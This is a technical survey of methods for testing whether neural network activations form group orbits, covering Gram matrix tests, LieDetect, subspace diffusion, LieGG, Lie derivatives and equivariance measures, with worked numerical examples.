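Suppose each activation x(g) belongs to a known group element g, such as an angle or a day of the week, and x(g) = R(g)v. Here v is a fixed starting point and R is a linear action by orthogonal matrices, the ones that preserve lengths and angles. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so

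⟨x(g), x(h)⟩ = ⟨R(g)v, R(h)v⟩ = ⟨v, R(g)⁻¹R(h)v⟩ = ⟨v, R(g⁻¹h)v⟩.

The right-hand side depends only on g⁻¹h, the element that takes g to h, so it can be written k(g⁻¹h). For rotations of a plane, g⁻¹h is the difference between two angles. Setting g = h shows that all the points are the same distance from the origin.

The converse also holds. Suppose there is a point for every group element, and the inner products have the form k(g⁻¹h). Let R(a) be the map that sends each x(g) to x(ag). The points may be linearly dependent, so this rule might contradict itself, but for any weights c,

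‖Σ c_g x(ag)‖² = Σ c_g c_h k((ag)⁻¹ah) = Σ c_g c_h k(g⁻¹h) = ‖Σ c_g x(g)‖².

A weighted sum of points that equals zero therefore still equals zero after the move, so R(a) is a well-defined linear map on the span of the points. It also preserves lengths. Moving by b and then by a is the same as moving by ab, so R(a)R(b) = R(ab), and each x(g) is R(g) applied to the point for the identity. The Gram matrix therefore has this pattern exactly when the points form an orbit of the group under a distance-preserving action.

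### Seven points on a circle

Take seven points numbered 0 to 6, with 6 followed by 0, and suppose that the inner product of two points d steps apart is

k(d) = 0.8 cos(2πd/7) + 0.2 cos(4πd/7).

This gives 1, 0.454, −0.358 and −0.596 for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four steps forward are three steps back, so the values then repeat in reverse. Each row of the Gram matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right:

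```
 1.000   0.454  −0.358  −0.596  −0.596  −0.358   0.454
 0.454   1.000   0.454  −0.358  −0.596  −0.596  −0.358
−0.358   0.454   1.000   0.454  −0.358  −0.596  −0.596
  …
```

A symmetric table of this size has 28 separate entries, and the pattern allows them only four values. One set of points with these inner products is

x(j) = (0.894 cos(2πj/7), 0.894 sin(2πj/7), 0.447 cos(4πj/7), 0.447 sin(4πj/7)),

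where 0.894 and 0.447 are the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. A step from one point to the next turns the first plane by 51.4° and the second by 102.9°. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 2.8 twice, 0.7 twice and 0 three times, so the points span four dimensions, with one pair of equal eigenvalues for each plane. Keeping two or four principal components leaves an orbit. Keeping three, as many plots do, cuts through the second plane and leaves points that are not all the same length.

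Measured activations never fit the pattern exactly, so one averages the entries for each d and checks how much variation remains around the averages. Small variation is not enough, because seven unrelated random vectors in thousands of dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so their Gram matrix also fits, with k close to zero for every d except 0. The true order must also fit better than shuffled orders. There are 5,040 ways to order seven points, but 42 of them (seven starting points times six step sizes) always fit equally well, because taking every second or third point also gives a table that depends only on the number of steps. The smallest p-value that shuffling can give is therefore 42 in 5,040, or 1 in 120. To show that weekdays follow the calendar rather than the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on, one must also check that k(1) is the largest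 value after k(0).

Even a perfect fit establishes only a cyclic group of order seven. For any whole numbers m and j,

cos(2π(m + 7)j/7) = cos(2πmj/7 + 2πj) = cos(2πmj/7),

and the same holds for sines. Frequencies m and m + 7 therefore agree at all seven points. The first plane could turn by 411.4° per step instead of 51.4° and pass through every point on schedule. The two motions differ only in between. Half a step after point 0, frequency 1 puts the first two coordinates at 25.7° around their circle, while frequency 8 puts them at 205.7°, on the opposite side. Infinitely many continuous actions fit the same seven points. Choosing the slowest is reasonable if one expects the network to vary smoothly, but the continuous circle is then an added assumption. Testing it requires activations between the points, which researchers have created for the days of the week. Nor does a good fit reveal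 where the pattern came from, since the statistics of text can produce such a Gram matrix by themselves.

### LieDetect

The Gram matrix test needs a label for every point and an action that preserves distances. *LieDetect* (Ennes and Tinarrage, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs neither. It takes an unlabelled list of points and a compact Lie group to try. (Compact groups include rotations but not translations along an endless line.) The user also supplies the dimension of the orbit, a neighbourhood size, a cutoff for discarding directions with little variance and, if the group's elements commute, a maximum frequency.

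The running example has 300 points near the curve (cos t, 2 sin t, cos 4t, sin 4t), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The curve is an orbit of the group of plane rotations acting on four-dimensional space, but the factor of 2 stretches the circle in the first two coordinates into an ellipse, so the action doesn't preserve distances. The algorithm first drops the low-variance directions, then whitens the points, which means multiplying them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix so that every remaining direction has the same variance. Whitening turns the ellipse back into a circle and makes the action orthogonal. Rescaling each point to length 1 would not do this.

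The second step, a method called LiePCA that Cahill and colleagues introduced, looks for generators. If exp(tA) maps the orbit to itself, then the velocity Ax at each point x must run along the orbit and not out of it. LieDetect estimates the tangent directions at each point by local PCA and computes

Λ(A) = Σ NᵢAPᵢ,

where Pᵢ projects onto the line through the ith point, and Nᵢ projects onto the directions perpendicular to the orbit there. Λ(A) is zero exactly when A gives a tangent velocity at every point. In four dimensions, A has 16 entries and Λ has 16 eigenvalues. In the example the smallest is 0.001 and the next is 0.102, so there is one generator. For an egg-shaped loop in a plane, no eigenvalue would be close to zero.

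A matrix with a small Λ(A) need not generate a compact group, and several such matrices need not be closed under the Lie bracket. The third step therefore searches only among true linear actions of the chosen group. In suitable coordinates, every action of the group of plane rotations on four dimensions turns two planes at whole-number frequencies. Limiting the frequencies to at most 4 left LieDetect with six candidates. For each, it searched all orientations of the two planes for the smallest Λ. Frequencies 1 and 4 gave the lowest value, 0.0000066, and the next best pair, 1 and 3, gave 0.0003.

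The last step applies the chosen action to one data point and finds the largest distance from any data point to the resulting orbit, which was 0.018. This distance is sensitive to noise and stray points. When Ennes and Tinarrage raised the noise to 0.03 and scattered 30 stray points among the 300, it rose to 1.128, even though the algorithm still found frequencies 1 and 4. As an alternative, they offer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points would have to move on average to be spread over the estimated orbits. It rose only from 0.335 to 0.392.

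The final distance matters because the search always returns a best action, even when the points form no orbit. To set a cutoff, Ennes and Tinarrage computed the distances between orbits of the same point under different actions of the same group. None was below 0.35, so they treat a smaller distance as a success. This cutoff doesn't account for noise. It is also based only on distances between orbits, so it doesn't show how close a set that is not an orbit could be to one. For instance, an orbit of an action with frequencies 1 and 100 winds so tightly around a torus that it passes near every point on it, so a search that allows high enough frequencies will fit any data on that torus. A researcher should run the same search on comparison data known not to form an orbit.

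Ennes and Tinarrage prove that the algorithm finds the right action, up to a change that leaves the orbit the same, if the points are close enough to being evenly spread over a true orbit. The theorem assumes that the user has chosen the right group, that the group is as large as the orbit's full symmetry group, and that the search finds the true minimum. If the group is smaller, the theorem guarantees only an orbit that lies close to the true one and may cover just part of it. The guaranteed accuracy improves slowly with more points, because tangent directions are hard to estimate. For N points on a curve, the error bound shrinks as N^(−1/16), so halving it takes about 65,000 times as many points. Weekday activations in seven tight clusters, as *Spokes, not a Ring* described, would not meet the even-spread condition.

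The algorithm did much better on clean artificial data than the bound suggests. It identified the action of the plane rotations in all 100 runs in each of four, six, eight and ten dimensions. For pairs of independent rotations, it succeeded in 82% of runs in six dimensions, 100% in eight and 98% in ten.

They also tested 130 images, made by shifting a picture of a gorilla sideways with wrap-around. After the images were reduced to eight dimensions, LieDetect found frequencies 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a distance of 0.0086. A continuous orbit should fit, because they prove that images made by any commuting set of pixel rearrangements lie on one. As with the seven points, the images establish only a cyclic group, here of order 130. The experiment does show that the method depends heavily on the tangent estimates. With two neighbours per point it worked up to 24 dimensions, but with ten neighbours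 it would already have failed at 10 dimensions.

Turning a three-dimensional figure of an armadillo in all directions was harder. They made 5,000 images on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells in each of three ways and reduced them to eight dimensions. LieDetect chose the same action of the three-dimensional rotations every time, but the distances differed:

| How the images were made | Largest distance to the orbit |
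|---|---|
| Turn the surface, then mark the cells it meets | 1.118 |
| Mark the cells, then turn the image | 0.352 |
| Turn sample points, then blur them onto the grid | 0.191 |

Only the last of the three cases passes the 0.35 cutoff. The object and the group were the same in all three, so the coarse grid was enough to keep the points from forming an orbit.

For network activations with 4,096 coordinates, Λ would have about 17 million rows, so using the method also requires drastically reducing their dimension first. Projecting an evenly sampled orbit of an orthogonal action gives another orbit if the projection keeps or drops all directions with equal variance together, as it did for the seven points. But noise can make it unclear which directions have equal variance.

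### When several groups share an orbit

A set of unlabelled points doesn't determine the group. The plane rotations trace the same circle whether they go around it once or three times, so LieDetect can recover only the ratios between frequencies. The unit sphere in four dimensions is an orbit of both the six-dimensional group of all rotations of that space and the three-dimensional group SU(2). Ennes and Tinarrage point out that no algorithm can distinguish such possibilities from the points alone.

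Other cases can be decided, because the number of near-zero eigenvalues of Λ gives an upper limit on the group's dimension and, up to redundancies, there are only finitely many compact groups below any given dimension. For 1,500 points on an orbit in six dimensions, Λ had three small eigenvalues, so the three-dimensional candidates were SU(2) and the group of three independent plane rotations. The final distance was 0.063 for SU(2), the correct group, and 0.751 for the other.

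The action with the lowest objective value can still be the wrong one. Ennes and Tinarrage sampled 3,000 rotation matrices of size 3×3 and treated the nine entries of each as coordinates. The action with the lowest value, 0.00002, corresponded to replacing each matrix M with gMg⁻¹, where g is a rotation. This maps the set of rotations to itself but preserves each rotation's angle, so one orbit can't contain rotations by different angles. The distance between the orbit and the sample was 2.658. The action with the next lowest value, 0.00004, corresponded to multiplying each M by g. Its orbit contains every rotation, and its distance from the sample was 0.061.

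A group can also act on a manifold that isn't a single orbit. On a Möbius strip, rotation carries each point around a loop but never from the centre of the strip to its edge. LieDetect found this action from 500 points, and the loops together covered the strip. A network's feature space could have a similar structure if turning an object moved its activation along a loop while some other property, such as size, determined which loop. The orbit claim would then hold for each loop separately. Identifying the real transformation that a fitted group corresponds to requires labelled inputs, as does testing the equivariance claim.

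### Splitting a manifold by subspace diffusion

In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020), Pfau, Higgins and colleagues tried to find the independent parts of a group without specifying the group. Their method uses holonomy, the way a direction can change when carried around a loop on a curved surface. Suppose someone walks from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole, keeping an arrow as parallel to itself as the surface allows. The arrow comes back turned by 90°.

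If a manifold is a product of two parts, such as an object's pose and the direction of the light, an arrow that points along one part still points along it after being carried along any path. A theorem by de Rham gives a converse. Under mild conditions, if carrying arrows around loops never mixes two perpendicular sets of directions, the manifold is a product. Testing every loop is impossible, so Pfau and colleagues connect each point to its nearest neighbours, estimate tangent spaces by local PCA, and find the rotation that best aligns each tangent space with the next. They then let sets of directions diffuse through this network of points. The sets that stay unchanged correspond to the independent parts, and a gap in the eigenvalues of the diffusion process shows how many there are.

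The method needs parts with holonomy. A circle has none, so on a torus made of two circles, every direction carried around a loop comes back unchanged, and nothing distinguishes the directions of the two circles from any other perpendicular pair. The method therefore can't separate the weekday from the month. With enough data, it did separate the factors of artificial products of up to five spheres and rotation groups.

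It also needs the true metric, the rule that fixes lengths and angles on the manifold. Pfau and colleagues tested this with a computer model of a rabbit, varying its pose and lighting independently. They gave the algorithm several versions of the data and measured the average angle between the directions it found and the true ones, in radians:

| Input to the algorithm | Average error |
|---|---|
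| True pose and lighting variables | 0.024 |
| The same, rotated at random | 0.024 |
| The same, each coordinate rescaled at random | 0.72 |
| The same, after a random linear map | 1.42 |
| Coordinates rebuilt from the true nearest neighbours | 0.37 |
| Pixels | 1.25 |
| Features of a trained autoencoder | 1.30 |
| Chance | 1.26 |

An error of 0.024 is about 1.4°. A random linear map is invertible, so it loses no information, but it raised the error to 81°. The method therefore depends almost entirely on having the right metric, or at least the right neighbours. The autoencoder's features did no better than chance, and Pfau and colleagues concluded that existing generative models of this kind do not learn the metric. Whitening could undo a linear distortion if the original variables have equal variance in every direction, but it could not undo the nonlinear distortion between pose and pixels.

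### Angles and lengths depend on coordinates

The problem with the metric affects more than one algorithm. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a network's features has to specify which changes of coordinates change only the description. If two settings of a network's weights compute the same function but give different values for some quantity, that quantity isn't a property of the function.

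Their clearest case is attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and uses only the inner product of the two. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves these products and the model's output unchanged, but changes the inner products between keys. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text. This leaves less freedom, but one can still rescale each of the rotated planes separately, so a circle of keys could become an ellipse with no effect on the model's output.

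This freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The example therefore applies to a Gram matrix test on keys but not to one on the residual stream. Yao and colleagues also consider the reply that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact. They accept this, but add that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

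The seven points show what a linear change can do to an orbit. Doubling the first coordinate leaves their squared lengths anywhere from 1.12 to 3.40, so the Gram matrix test fails. But if M is the stretch and R is the old step, the matrix MRM⁻¹ still carries each stretched point to the next, and it has the same eigenvalues as R. The tests divide as follows:

| Test | Rotation or uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
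|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix depends only on the step between points | Survives | Fails |
| The same test after whitening | Survives | Survives |
| One matrix carries every point to the next | Survives | Survives |
| Frequencies of that matrix | Survive | Survive |
| Generators are closed under the Lie bracket | Survives | Survives |
| LieDetect, if it discards no directions | Survives | Survives |
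| Subspace diffusion | Survives | Fails |

Tests whose results are unchanged by any linear map ignore some of the geometry. Whitening the seven points keeps frequencies 1 and 2 but replaces the weights 0.8 and 0.2 with equal ones. The inner products for points zero, one, two and three steps apart become 4, 0.80, −2.25 and −0.55, so points three steps apart are now closer together than points two steps apart. The choice of coordinates therefore determines whether Monday is more similar to Wednesday or to Thursday.

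With few points, these tests can also pass trivially. Seven points with mean zero usually span six dimensions, and whitening then makes them all equally distant from each other, so they fit a cyclic group in any order. Yao and colleagues cite the same problem in comparisons between networks. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a similarity measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps generally can't distinguish one set of activations from another. The test is informative again if the seven points span only four dimensions, because a step matrix then has 16 unknown entries and must satisfy 24 independent conditions.

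Noisy activations usually span more than four dimensions, so in practice one keeps only the top four principal components. But the ranking of components by variance depends on the metric. Yao and colleagues make this point about a network-comparison method that truncates the data before a step unaffected by linear maps, and it applies equally to LieDetect's variance cutoff. An orbit test on a few noisy points therefore has to use the original lengths and angles at some step, and anyone reporting such a test should specify which step.

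### Orders that do not wrap around

Many variables, such as bracket depth in a program, have an order but no cycle. The natural group is then the real numbers under addition, and the data cover only part of an orbit. The simplest case is a set of points evenly spaced along a straight line. Their inner products depend on where the origin is, but their distances depend only on the number of steps between them, so the test should use distances. The group then acts by translation, which is linear only if each point has an extra coordinate fixed at 1. If the inner products also depend only on the number of steps, then by a theorem of Carathéodory they are a weighted sum of cosines, so a one-parameter group of rotations carries each point to the next even though the variable has no cycle.

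In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied variables of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a variable and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

| Variable | Values | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 |
| Column of a table | 0–8 | 1 |
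| Row of a table | 0–14 | 1–4 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | usually 2–3 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 |

The counts for bracket depth and columns are for the middle and later layers. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, indentation and rows also collapsed to nearly one dimension. The averages for number size showed no clear order, even though a linear probe (a simple model trained to read the variable off the activations) could partly recover number size. So an ordered variable doesn't always produce an ordered curve. The study measures dimension and order but doesn't test whether a group carries one value to the next, so its results are relevant to the manifold claim but don't settle the orbit claim.

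The published similarities allow a rough orbit test for bracket depth. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in a different direction from the others, and the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction. Under a distance-preserving linear action, depths 0 and 2 would have to be as similar as depths 5 and 7, which they clearly are not. The single component is also weak evidence of a curve, because a line will fit ten nearly identical averages and one distant one whatever the network has learned about depth.

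A linear action that doesn't preserve distances could still produce this arrangement. If each step multiplies the distance to some limit point by 0.2, for example, the first two points are far apart and the later ones bunch together. One could test for this by checking whether each gap is the same fraction of the one before, a property that any invertible linear map preserves. LieDetect would miss such an action because the group is not compact. Table columns are a better candidate for an orbit, because probes identified the column with 98% to 99.6% accuracy on new data, so the averages can't all have merged. The spacing between these averages would show whether they form an orbit.

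Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the averages when it turns them into queries. Their "twist" score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after. For indentation, the highest score was 0.803 in Qwen3-4B, against 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models. Yao and colleagues object to quantities such as distances between queries. In the Gemma models, rescaling the queries and keys in opposite ways could change the twist scores without changing the model's outputs, so the gap between the models is hard to interpret.

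In another experiment, Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's coordinates along the top three components with those from a token with a different value. The accuracy of the probe for table columns in Gemma-2-9B fell from 94% to 11%, whereas doing the same along three random directions changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The information about the column is therefore concentrated in those three directions. But because the probe is not part of the model, the experiment doesn't test whether the model's output depends on those directions, as they acknowledge.

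## Reading learned symmetries out of a trained network

LieDetect searches for a group in a set of points. One can also search for a group in the function a network computes, by testing which transformations of the input leave the output unchanged. This works on networks that were not trained to have group structure.

### Finding generators as a null space

Let f be a trained network with one output, and suppose that f(exp(tA)x) = f(x) for every t and every input x in the data. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so the derivative of the left-hand side at t = 0 must be zero. By the chain rule,

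J(x)Ax = 0,

where J(x) is the row of derivatives of f with respect to each input coordinate. Since Ax is the velocity with which x sets off, the equation requires x to move along a surface on which f is constant. LieDetect imposes a similar condition, but with tangent directions estimated from the points instead of derivatives of a network.

The equation expands to Σ Jᵢ(x)Aᵢⱼxⱼ = 0, which is linear in the entries of A. In *LieGG*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) collected these equations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per entry of A, and applied singular value decomposition to it. This splits the space of possible matrices A into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. A direction with singular value zero satisfies every equation and so generates a symmetry, while one with a small singular value nearly satisfies them.

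For example, let f(x) = |x|² = x₁² + x₂² in the plane. Its derivatives are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so after dividing by 2 the equation is

a₁₁x₁² + (a₁₂ + a₂₁)x₁x₂ + a₂₂x₂² = 0.

The point (1, 0) gives a₁₁ = 0, the point (0, 1) gives a₂₂ = 0, and the point (0.71, 0.71) then gives a₁₂ = −a₂₁. The only matrices left are multiples of the rotation generator.

But three equations in four unknowns always have a nonzero solution, so three points can't show whether the function has a symmetry. The function x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, whose level curves are rounded squares, gives the same rotation generator at these three points. A fourth point, (0.6, 0.8), distinguishes the two functions. The rotation generator still satisfies the equation for |x|² there, but the equation for x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is 0.173a₁₂ + 0.307a₂₁ = 0, which leaves only A = 0.

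Moskalev and colleagues derived two scores from the decomposition. Symmetry variance is the square of the smallest singular value divided by the number of inputs, and measures how far the network is from being exactly invariant. Symmetry bias is the distance between a recovered generator and the closest true one, when the true group is known.

They first trained a perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) on a function of two five-dimensional vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating both vectors together leaves this function unchanged, and rotations in five dimensions have ten independent generators. Ten singular values of the trained network were close to zero, and the corresponding directions were rotation generators. A small training set was enough to recover the generators correctly, while more data made the network closer to invariant.

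For images, Moskalev and colleagues considered only transformations that move the points of the image plane by a 2 × 2 matrix, because an unrestricted matrix A for a 28 × 28 pixel image would have 614,656 entries. This leaves four unknowns, which cover rotation, scaling and shear about the centre. In this form, the method can't discover shifts, colour changes or 3D rotations of an object. Their published code also differentiates the sum of the ten class scores, so it misses changes in individual scores that cancel in the sum.

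A 2-layer perceptron with 40,000 parameters and a 6-layer one with 160,000 were trained on rotated MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits turned by random angles. Both yielded something close to the rotation generator, but the smaller network's version also scaled and sheared the image. Because this comparison changes depth and size together, a second experiment used networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters and one to five hidden layers. Networks with more parameters were more nearly invariant and had more accurate generators. When the number of parameters was fixed and large enough, deeper networks were more invariant than wider ones, but beyond three hidden layers the accuracy of the generator fluctuated. Test accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias, so networks that classify equally well can differ in how well they have learned the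 symmetry.

### What an invariant output leaves open

LieGG recovers a generator that acts on the input, and the generator's existence doesn't imply that anything in feature space moves along an orbit. For example, the function |x|² has perfect rotational symmetry, but its only feature doesn't change when x rotates.

The same is true of a network with hidden layers. Let h compute the hidden activations and F compute the output from them. The output is invariant whenever F is constant along the path that h(exp(tA)x) traces as t varies. The path could be a single point if h has already discarded the angle. It could also be a circle whose radius F computes, or an egg-shaped loop on which F happens to be constant. J(x)Ax is zero in all three cases, but only the circle is evidence for the orbit claim in any interesting sense.

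Moskalev and colleagues found that hidden layers can differ even when outputs agree. They trained a 7-layer perceptron in several ways, for example by training its first three layers separately beforehand. The last two layers had nearly the same symmetry scores each time, but the scores of the middle layers depended on the training method.

In convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, the presence of an orbit can depend on the layer. When the image shifts, the filter responses shift with it, so the responses to all the shifted copies form an orbit. Many of these networks then average each filter's response over the whole image, which removes all information about position and shrinks the orbit to a point. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) proves that a very wide network of this kind assigns the same similarity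 to any two shifted copies of an image, whatever the shifts.

### The Lie derivative

To measure equivariance in a hidden layer, one has to allow the features to move. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform the input slightly, undo the change that this should have caused in the features, and measure what remains. If A generates the transformation of the input and B generates the expected transformation of the features, the Lie derivative is

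L(x) = d/dt [exp(−tB) f(exp(tA)x)] at t = 0, which equals J(x)Ax − Bf(x).

For a connected group, f is equivariant exactly when the Lie derivative L(x) is zero for every generator and every input. LieGG assumes that B = 0 and solves L(x) = 0 for A, whereas computing the Lie derivative requires the researcher to supply both A and B. Averaging the squared length of L(x) over inputs and dividing by the number of features gives the local equivariance error. The chain rule also splits L(x) into a sum with one term per layer, so researchers can see which layers break equivariance.

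Gruver and colleagues measured how invariant 410 pretrained image classifiers were to shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more invariant than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, even though only the convolutional networks are designed to respond to shifts in a regular way. More accurate models were more invariant, whatever their architecture. Larger models, more data and better training all improved invariance more than a blurring filter that engineers had developed for this purpose.

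These models date from 2022 or earlier, but the explanation applies to any network that works on a pixel grid. A grid can only represent waves up to a certain frequency, and faster waves appear as slower ones (aliasing). Suppose a row of 8 pixels contains a wave with 3 cycles, and a layer squares each value. Squaring doubles the frequency to 6 cycles, but 8 pixels can show at most 4, so the result looks like a wave with 2 cycles. If the image shifts right by a small fraction of a pixel, this slower wave moves left three times as far. After a shift of exactly one pixel, the wave is where it should be, so tests that use only whole-pixel shifts miss the problem.

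In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinear functions like this one and from layers that reduce the resolution. In transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most error. Errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on photographs of retinas and tissue samples. A symmetry measured on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

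*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) partly contradicts the survey of 410 models. It reports that data augmentation (training on transformed copies of the data), smaller capacity and convolutions all increase learned equivariance. The disagreement may arise partly because this study compared individual feature maps inside the network, while the survey looked at outputs.

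### Checking the measures

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested measures of equivariance on networks whose symmetry they knew. A lower score should mean a more equivariant network. One network was exactly equivariant by design to rotations of a point cloud, and the others were perceptrons.

| Network | Local equivariance error | LieGG symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
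|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Perceptron trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0576 | 0.0087 |
| Perceptron trained without rotations | 0.6413 | 0.0685 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained perceptron | 0.2518 | 0.1695 | 0.4601 |

The local equivariance error, calculated here as the length of L(x) divided by the length of the features, ranked the equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The equivariant network scored badly because the error was calculated with the wrong B. If the features rotate at the same rate as the input but B is set to 0, the computed error J(x)Ax is exactly as long as f(x), which would explain a score so close to 1. The untrained network scored well because its features barely responded to the input.

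LieGG ranked these networks correctly, but it tests only for invariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to a network whose outputs rotate with the input, the measured symmetry variance was 0.437, even though the network was exactly equivariant.

Their own measure uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't require B. CKA compares the Gram matrix of the activations for a set of inputs with that for the transformed inputs, after subtracting each set's mean activation. It is 1 exactly when the two matrices are proportional. An orthogonal action on the features leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so a CKA below 1 rules out equivariance with an orthogonal action.

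A CKA of 1 is much weaker evidence. An invariant layer scores 1 because its output doesn't change. The raw pixels of an image also score 1 under quarter turns, because these only rearrange the pixels. A high score in an early layer therefore may not reflect anything the network learned. Comparing trained networks with each other is more informative. Across six kinds of task, from image recognition to predicting fluid flow, Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer. The exception was the task of adding colour to black-and-white images.

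*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each layer's equivariance and invariance separately, from 0 to 1. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover the spatial pattern of the original activations from the transformed ones. The invariance score is high only if the pattern also stays in place. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the equivariance score fell from about 0.95 in the early layers to about 0.45 in the deeper ones, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to about 0.3. Data augmentation raised the deep layers' equivariance score to 0.62 and their invariance score to 0.41.

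The low invariance score in the deepest layers means the features still change a good deal when the image does. It is less clear how much of the fall in equivariance reflects lost information, because Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score drops when a rotation moves information between channels (a layer's separate feature maps) as well as between positions, even if no information is lost.

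### Recent vision models

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of images with those of rotated copies in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In all four models, similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2, so the features are not invariant to rotation. But a point moving around a circle also becomes less similar to its starting point, at least for the first half turn, so falling similarity is compatible with both a group orbit and a path without group structure.

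*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) trained probes on each layer of several models to judge whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. The early and middle layers did well on photorealistic scenes and on some of the block figures that psychologists use. Most models lost this information towards the last layers, but DINOv3 kept it. In most of these models, the middle layers are therefore the place to start looking for an orbit. A successful probe doesn't establish that there is one, because it could read an angle just as well from an egg-shaped loop.

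A researcher could also mistake the symmetry of a test image for a property of the network. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) passed 360 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character through ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2-S. It avoided the numeral 0 because a 0 looks much the same after a partial turn, so the network's activations would nearly repeat before the image completed a full rotation.

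In robot control, the output itself should rotate when the scene does, because the arm has to reach in a different direction. *EquiVLA* (2026) measured how far models depart from this rule at eight angles, using 500 observations. GR00T N1.5, which has no built-in rotational structure, had an average error of 7.754, compared with 0.284 for a version with such structure. Training alone had evidently not taught GR00T N1.5 the rule with any precision.

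### Rotated families of units

Individual units provide a different kind of evidence. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many families of units in InceptionV1 that detect the same pattern in different orientations, sizes or colours. One family consists of ten curve detectors. If their orientations are evenly spaced, turning the image by 36° moves each detector's activation to the next detector. A permutation matrix describes this change, so image rotations by multiples of 36° act linearly on the ten activations as a cyclic group of order ten.

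How well the action extends to all angles depends on how sharply each detector is tuned. If a detector switches on abruptly as the image turns, its response contains many fast waves. Ten units are too few to distinguish these from slower waves, just as 8 pixels were, so the continuous action is only approximate.

The weights between layers have the same symmetry. The weights from one curve detector to the next layer's curve detectors are rotated copies of the weights from another. Other circuits combine a whole family into one unit. For example, a circle detector combines curve detectors of every orientation, so its response does not depend on orientation. Both kinds of circuit are some evidence for the use claim, because later units depend on the family in a way that matches its symmetry. The circle detector also shows a trained network building an invariant feature by discarding an angle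 that an earlier layer contained.

Olah and colleagues note that some families have gaps where a unit is missing, and that others, such as dog-head detectors for long and short snouts, don't correspond to a group. They also chose the clearest circuits as illustrations.

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, looked for a continuous group in the weights. They trained a convolutional network on small greyscale photographs and added two components modelled on the visual system. One, a single filter applied before everything else, became almost perfectly round during training. The other was a set of learned connections between the filters of the first layer, most of which detect edges at particular angles. A standard model of the visual cortex, based on the group of rotations and shifts of the plane, predicts that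 such connections follow circular arcs, and the learned connections around one filter followed them closely.

That result is narrower than the title suggests. The convolutions had already built in the shifts, the analysis covered only 48 of the 64 filters, and the match concerns connections between filters rather than how activations change as an image rotates. Edges in natural photographs also tend to line up along similar curves, so the match may reflect a regularity in the training data.

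### Symmetries seen for only some classes

A network trained on every digit at every angle could recognise rotated digits without having learned anything general about rotation. Perin and Deny tested this by training networks on MNIST digits at eight angles but leaving out the upright images of one digit. A network that had learned rotation from the other nine digits should recognise the missing images. A perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did far worse on them than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved gradually when the training set included more angles, without a sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned a general rule.

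Their explanation uses the fact that training a very wide network is equivalent to kernel regression. This method predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, using a measure of similarity that the architecture fixes in advance. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, each consisting of one image at N angles, and arrange the 2N images so that the classes alternate. If the similarity of two images depends only on the number of steps between them, the table of similarities has the same repeating pattern as the Gram matrix of an orbit. The error in predicting one missing label is then

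ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table and λ_N belongs to the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1.

Suppose each class has two images, and the similarity is 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between images on opposite sides. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, where the last is λ_N, and the error is 5/1.99, or about 2.5. The prediction for a missing +1 is about −1.5, which is the wrong class. If the classes are less alike, with a similarity of 0.1 between neighbours, λ_N rises to 1.0 and the error falls to 0.95, so the prediction is 0.05, which is barely right.

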